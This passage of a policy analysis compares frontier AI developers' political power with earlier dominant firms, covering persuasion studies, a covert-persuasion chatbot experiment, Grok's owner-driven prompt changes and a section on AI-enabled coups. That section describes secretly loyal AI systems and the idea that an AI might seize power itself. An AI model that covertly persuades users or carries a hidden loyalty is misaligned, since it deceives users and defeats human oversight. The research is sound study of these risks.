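| They seek contracts and appeal to the national interest | All the leading American developers have done both | Whether a government that depends on a developer will shield it from regulation | High for the behavior, low for its success |
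| Open withholding is rare and aims to stop precedents | Developers have made few threats | What a developer would do if its users had no good substitute | Medium |
| Governments assert control over security | Washington has restricted models and excluded a supplier | Whether Congress will make such control permanent | High for intervention, low for binding law |

The companies' actions by the accord's deadlines will soon add some evidence. If they hire auditors but never let them publish criticism, self-regulation will have given the government little control. If an auditor reports a serious problem and a developer delays a profitable model because of it, the voluntary approach will have achieved more than its critics expect.

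## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The five predictions assume that AI developers resemble earlier telegraph, telephone and internet companies. But AI developers differ from them in at least nine ways. Some of these differences are already visible, and others depend on what AI will be able to do.

| Difference from earlier dominant firms | Effect on developers' political power | Observed or forecast |
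|---|---|---|
| Several developers have models of similar ability | Weaker | Observed, but could end |
| Anyone can download models some months behind the best | Weaker | Observed |
| Most developers need other companies' chips, money and electricity | Weaker | Observed |
| Much of the public distrusts AI | Weaker | Distrust observed, political effect forecast |
| The product can persuade its users | Stronger | Observed in experiments, but not in an election |
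| It can do political staff work cheaply | Stronger or weaker | Partly observed, political effect forecast |
| It could replace people who might refuse orders | Stronger | Forecast |
| Developers have better models than they release | Stronger | Observed, but nobody outside knows how much it matters |
| A model can have political effects that nobody chose | Unclear | Observed in tests |

### Rivals and downloadable models

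In 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. OpenAI was then the clear leader. Three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models of similar ability. The forecast could still come true if training becomes so expensive that only one developer can afford it.

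Most of the older cases are of little help in understanding the politics of a market with several competitors, because Western Union, Standard Oil, AT&T and Google's search engine each held 80 to 90 percent of their markets. Uber and Lyft are a closer match. They competed for the same riders but campaigned together for Proposition 22, because the law they wanted to escape threatened both. AI developers could also unite against a rule that hurts all of them, though so far they have often taken different sides.

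A choice of developers protects customers only if they can switch. One way to check is to look at what business customers did during the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's two best models were off the market. If most moved to a competitor and stayed there, a developer has little leverage when it threatens to withdraw its service. If they waited for the models to return, it has more leverage than you would expect from the number of competitors.

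Governments can also fall back on open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, so the developer can't cut off existing users. AT&T's customers had no such option. The top developers are some months ahead of open-weight models, but how much leverage this gives them depends on the use. A tax office that drafts letters with AI would hardly notice the difference, but an agency defending its networks against attackers who have the newest model might. If governments make concessions to keep access to the newest models even for work that an open-weight model could do, the lead gives developers more leverage than this reasoning implies.

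### Suppliers

Most AI developers rely on other companies for chips, data centers and money, whereas AT&T made its own equipment and Standard Oil owned its refineries. A government can therefore pressure an AI developer indirectly, by restricting chip sales or delaying a connection to the electricity grid. Voters can also apply indirect pressure by rejecting data centers, as they did in November 2026.

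But suppliers also profit when AI grows, so they can be powerful allies. To see who has the influence, researchers could look at questions on which developers and suppliers disagree. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants stricter limits on exports of advanced chips, and those limits would reduce Nvidia's sales. If policy on such questions usually matches what the suppliers want, some of the power people attribute to AI developers belongs to their suppliers.

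Google is an exception because it designs its own AI chips and can pay for its data centers with advertising profits. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 6,000 companies that Google has acquired, supported or invested in, though this figure overstates Google's control because the support was sometimes only in kind. The paper also notes that the European Commission reviewed fewer than 2 percent of Google's more than 250 acquisitions, and never reviewed its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which later developed Gemini. The history of dominant firms therefore applies more directly to Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

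### Users who distrust the technology

In Culpepper and Thelen's theory, a platform is powerful when its users take its side against the government. AI developers have many users, but surveys suggest they may lack this support. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter did so daily. But only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one, as Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents thought that AI replaces workers and benefits only companies, and these respondents tended to favor taxing and regulating AI.

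People distrusted Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal but kept using it, which makes it the closest precedent for frontier AI. However, they had liked Facebook before the scandal, whereas many people have distrusted AI from the start.

An opinion about AI in general is also different from an opinion about one's own chatbot. Someone may fear that AI will cause unemployment and still be furious if a new law makes their chatbot worse. Pew Research Center found that one in ten Americans use chatbots for emotional support, and these users may defend the service more fiercely than riders defended Uber. Pollsters could ask users whether they would oppose a safety rule that made their own chatbot slower or more expensive. Counting calls to Congress when a popular model becomes unavailable would be a better test.

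### Chatbots that try to persuade

A telephone company could not join its customers' conversations, but an AI developer can have its chatbot argue for a political view in any conversation with a user.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual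 claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A dominant developer has less of an advantage in making chatbots persuasive than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The researchers estimate that training with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points. Many groups could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, but few already have hundreds of millions of users.

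People's views of candidates seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Scientific American, the chats shifted people's views by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, still more than a typical campaign advertisement does. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them.

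AI can also persuade people better than skilled debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its replies to match, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

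In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore be especially useful for appeals like Uber's and TikTok's, in which a company needs its supporters to vote or call Congress.

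### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic or cause with a model, so the results do not show what a developer could achieve while people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with their own chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They paid American registered voters to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight. One group kept using the ordinary chatbot. The second used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

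The single open conversation moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 21 percentage points. Stealth persuasion shifted it by about one point, which could be due to chance.

Stealth persuasion had little effect because the subject rarely came up and the messages did little to persuade the people who received them. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw it do so. Among people who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. This may be because a passing remark is less convincing than a whole conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got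 more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it after the study.

How many votes a developer could change through stealth persuasion depends on its share of the market. About half of American adults use chatbots. If one developer had all of these users and changed one vote in a hundred among them, support for its preferred side would rise by roughly half a percentage point. With a third of the users, the gain would be about a sixth of a point, which could decide only a very close election.

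The effect could be much larger if people began to ask chatbots how to vote, because the conversation would then resemble the open one in the experiment, but few do so far. In October 2026, 8 percent of Americans told Pew that they used chatbots for election information, according to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026). Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 included a request for a voting recommendation.

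The experiment could also underestimate what a determined company could do. The researchers kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive or slant its answers on many topics. But a broader slant is easier to detect. Auditors could regularly ask each chatbot the same political questions and look for sudden changes.

### Grok and its owner

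The best-documented cases of a developer changing its chatbot's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. On May 14, another change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one user who had asked only for a baseball player's statistics. Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide, according to SpaceDaily.

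xAI blamed an unauthorized change both times, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident it promised to publish the prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. If its explanation is true, a single employee could change the political answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

Other changes followed Musk's own complaints. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his favorite concerns.

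An owner can steer a model's political answers through system prompts, but not precisely. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had given it at different times. By July 11, 2025, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which is strong evidence that the company's choices caused the shift. But Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. And after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect" in early July, it praised Hitler. The company apologized and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

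Grok could also adopt Musk's views without being told to. When the programmer Simon Willison asked a new version of Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's posts before answering (Willison 2025, *Grok*). In a statement Willison reproduced, xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said.

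In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) notes that its article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, repeated an accusation Musk had made against him. But *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found no sign that Grokipedia generally favors the politicians Musk supports. The study used software that estimates an author's political sympathies to compare Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's read as more liberal for liberal politicians and more conservative for conservative ones. The shift was not detectably larger for Republicans in races where Musk's super PAC had spent at least $100,000, but with only 27 such politicians, the comparison could have missed a small difference.

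In the Grok cases, a company with a politically active owner used its service to promote political views. Nobody has shown that this changed a vote or a law. To find out, researchers could randomly assign X users to versions of Grok with and without the editorial instructions, as they did with X's feeds.

### Cheaper political staff work

AI can also do work that companies now pay political staff to do. In one experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whom they paid £140 an hour. AI was more than three times as effective at raising money for Save the Children. At the canvassers' rate, a 14-minute conversation would cost about £33 in pay alone, far more than running a model for that long. There is less evidence on other political work, such as drafting amendments or tracking bills.

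If AI makes staff work cheaper, small organizations might benefit more than dominant ones. In the two-firm example based on Cowgill and colleagues' model, a firm that lobbies alone gains 1.125, and a merged firm gains 6.75. If a policy department costs 2, only the merged firm will set one up. If AI cuts the cost to 1, one of the separate firms will set one up too. Legislators' aides could also use AI to check what lobbyists tell them. But AI developers would gain an advantage if they kept the best tools for themselves or their allies.

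Like AI, the telephone made political organizing cheaper, but people still had to do the talking, so its history is a poor guide to AI's political effects. Lobbying reports could provide an early sign of how AI is changing who has influence. AI is probably spreading influence if many small companies and charities start lobbying without hiring more staff, and probably concentrating it if only the largest spenders achieve more per dollar.

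### AI-enabled coups

Every company and government in the older cases needed people to carry out its decisions, and those people could refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. In 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup attempt collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, but a small group with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks might not need them. They see three dangers:

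- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, and wait for governments or armies to adopt them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning and carrying out a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to plot a coup, so the danger comes from governments as well as companies. It recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Competition among developers would then make a coup harder than it would be under a monopoly.

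This may not happen soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI's abilities improve quickly, people and institutions will adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their layouts and ways of working. If armies are as slow, rulers will need human soldiers for decades, and legislators will have time to make rules.

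But a coup does not require the whole economy to adopt AI. Adoption by an army or a few important agencies could be enough, and fear of falling behind a rival country could speed that up. Within about two years, Claude became important enough to the Pentagon that officials threatened to force Anthropic to provide it. That is much faster than the adoption of electric motors, though Claude was assisting soldiers rather than replacing them.

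Another objection is that plotters would have to trust the AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that someone who uses AI to seize power would also make it very easy for the AI to take power itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not make a reckless one less dangerous.

Developers could also train AI models to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as orders to take part in a coup, as soldiers are supposed to. In the Anthropic case, however, the appeals court treated the possibility that Claude would refuse a military order as a security risk. A government that accepts only models that never refuse would remove a safeguard against its own leaders.

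In an early dispute over secret loyalties, the government suggested that Anthropic might secretly alter its models, but Judge Lin was not persuaded. Nobody has publicly documented an AI system with a secret loyalty in military use, so this part of the argument is a forecast. Warning signs would include armed units that can operate without human crews, emergency powers that let one person command them, and military AI contracts without independent audits.

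### Models that outsiders cannot test

In 1911 anyone could see how many refineries Standard Oil had. Outsiders can't judge an AI developer's capabilities as easily, because developers train and test models before releasing them and keep some for internal use. Anthropic, for example, first offered Mythos only for defensive cybersecurity work.

A developer could gain leverage from an unreleased model by using it, for instance to plan a lobbying campaign or find weaknesses in other organizations' software, or by offering officials early access as a favor. No developer is known to have changed a political decision by either method, but both would be hard to detect.

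Hidden models matter most if one developer is much further ahead than it seems. If three developers' released models are equally good and each has an internal model three months ahead, none has an advantage over the others. But if one developer's internal model is a year ahead, that developer has a nine-month lead that no public test would reveal. The auditors developers have agreed to hire could report such gaps if they get access to internal models. Governments could also publish which officials receive early access, so researchers can check whether those officials later favor the developer.

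### Political effects that nobody chose

A model can also influence politics without anyone at the company wanting it to. In a study that Stanford GSB describes, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, reports that respondents considered Grok the most left-wing of all, contrary to what Musk wanted. Gab, a right-wing social network, said it had built its model Arya on conservative principles, but in a *Washington Post* test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A likely reason is that these models learned from much the same text as their competitors,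 or even from their competitors' answers.

A model's apparent leaning also depends on the question. In October 2026 researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. Grok often drew on conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers. The researchers used a version for software developers, so these results do not show what ordinary users see, and OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT declined to say whom to vote for. But Sizov adds that the study's leader later used simple tricks to get similar recommendations from the consumer apps.

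Some unintended effects have nothing to do with ideology. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 14 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Someone who relied on such an answer could lose their vote, even though no company gains from it.

Most of the older cases involve decisions by identifiable people. Orton resisted Congress's demands for telegrams, and Musk refused to extend Starlink's coverage. The closest precedent for an effect that nobody chose is Twitter's algorithm, which boosted right-leaning politicians, possibly by accident. A law against deliberate manipulation would not cover unintended effects, and showing that a chatbot is biased does not prove that its developer is exercising political power.

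The difference shrinks once a company knows about the effect. A developer that finds its model favors a party or policy has to decide whether to correct the bias. Researchers could compare how quickly developers fix slants that hurt their own interests, such as answers in favor of strict AI regulation, with how quickly they fix slants that help them. If developers consistently leave the helpful slants in place, the bias is no longer accidental.
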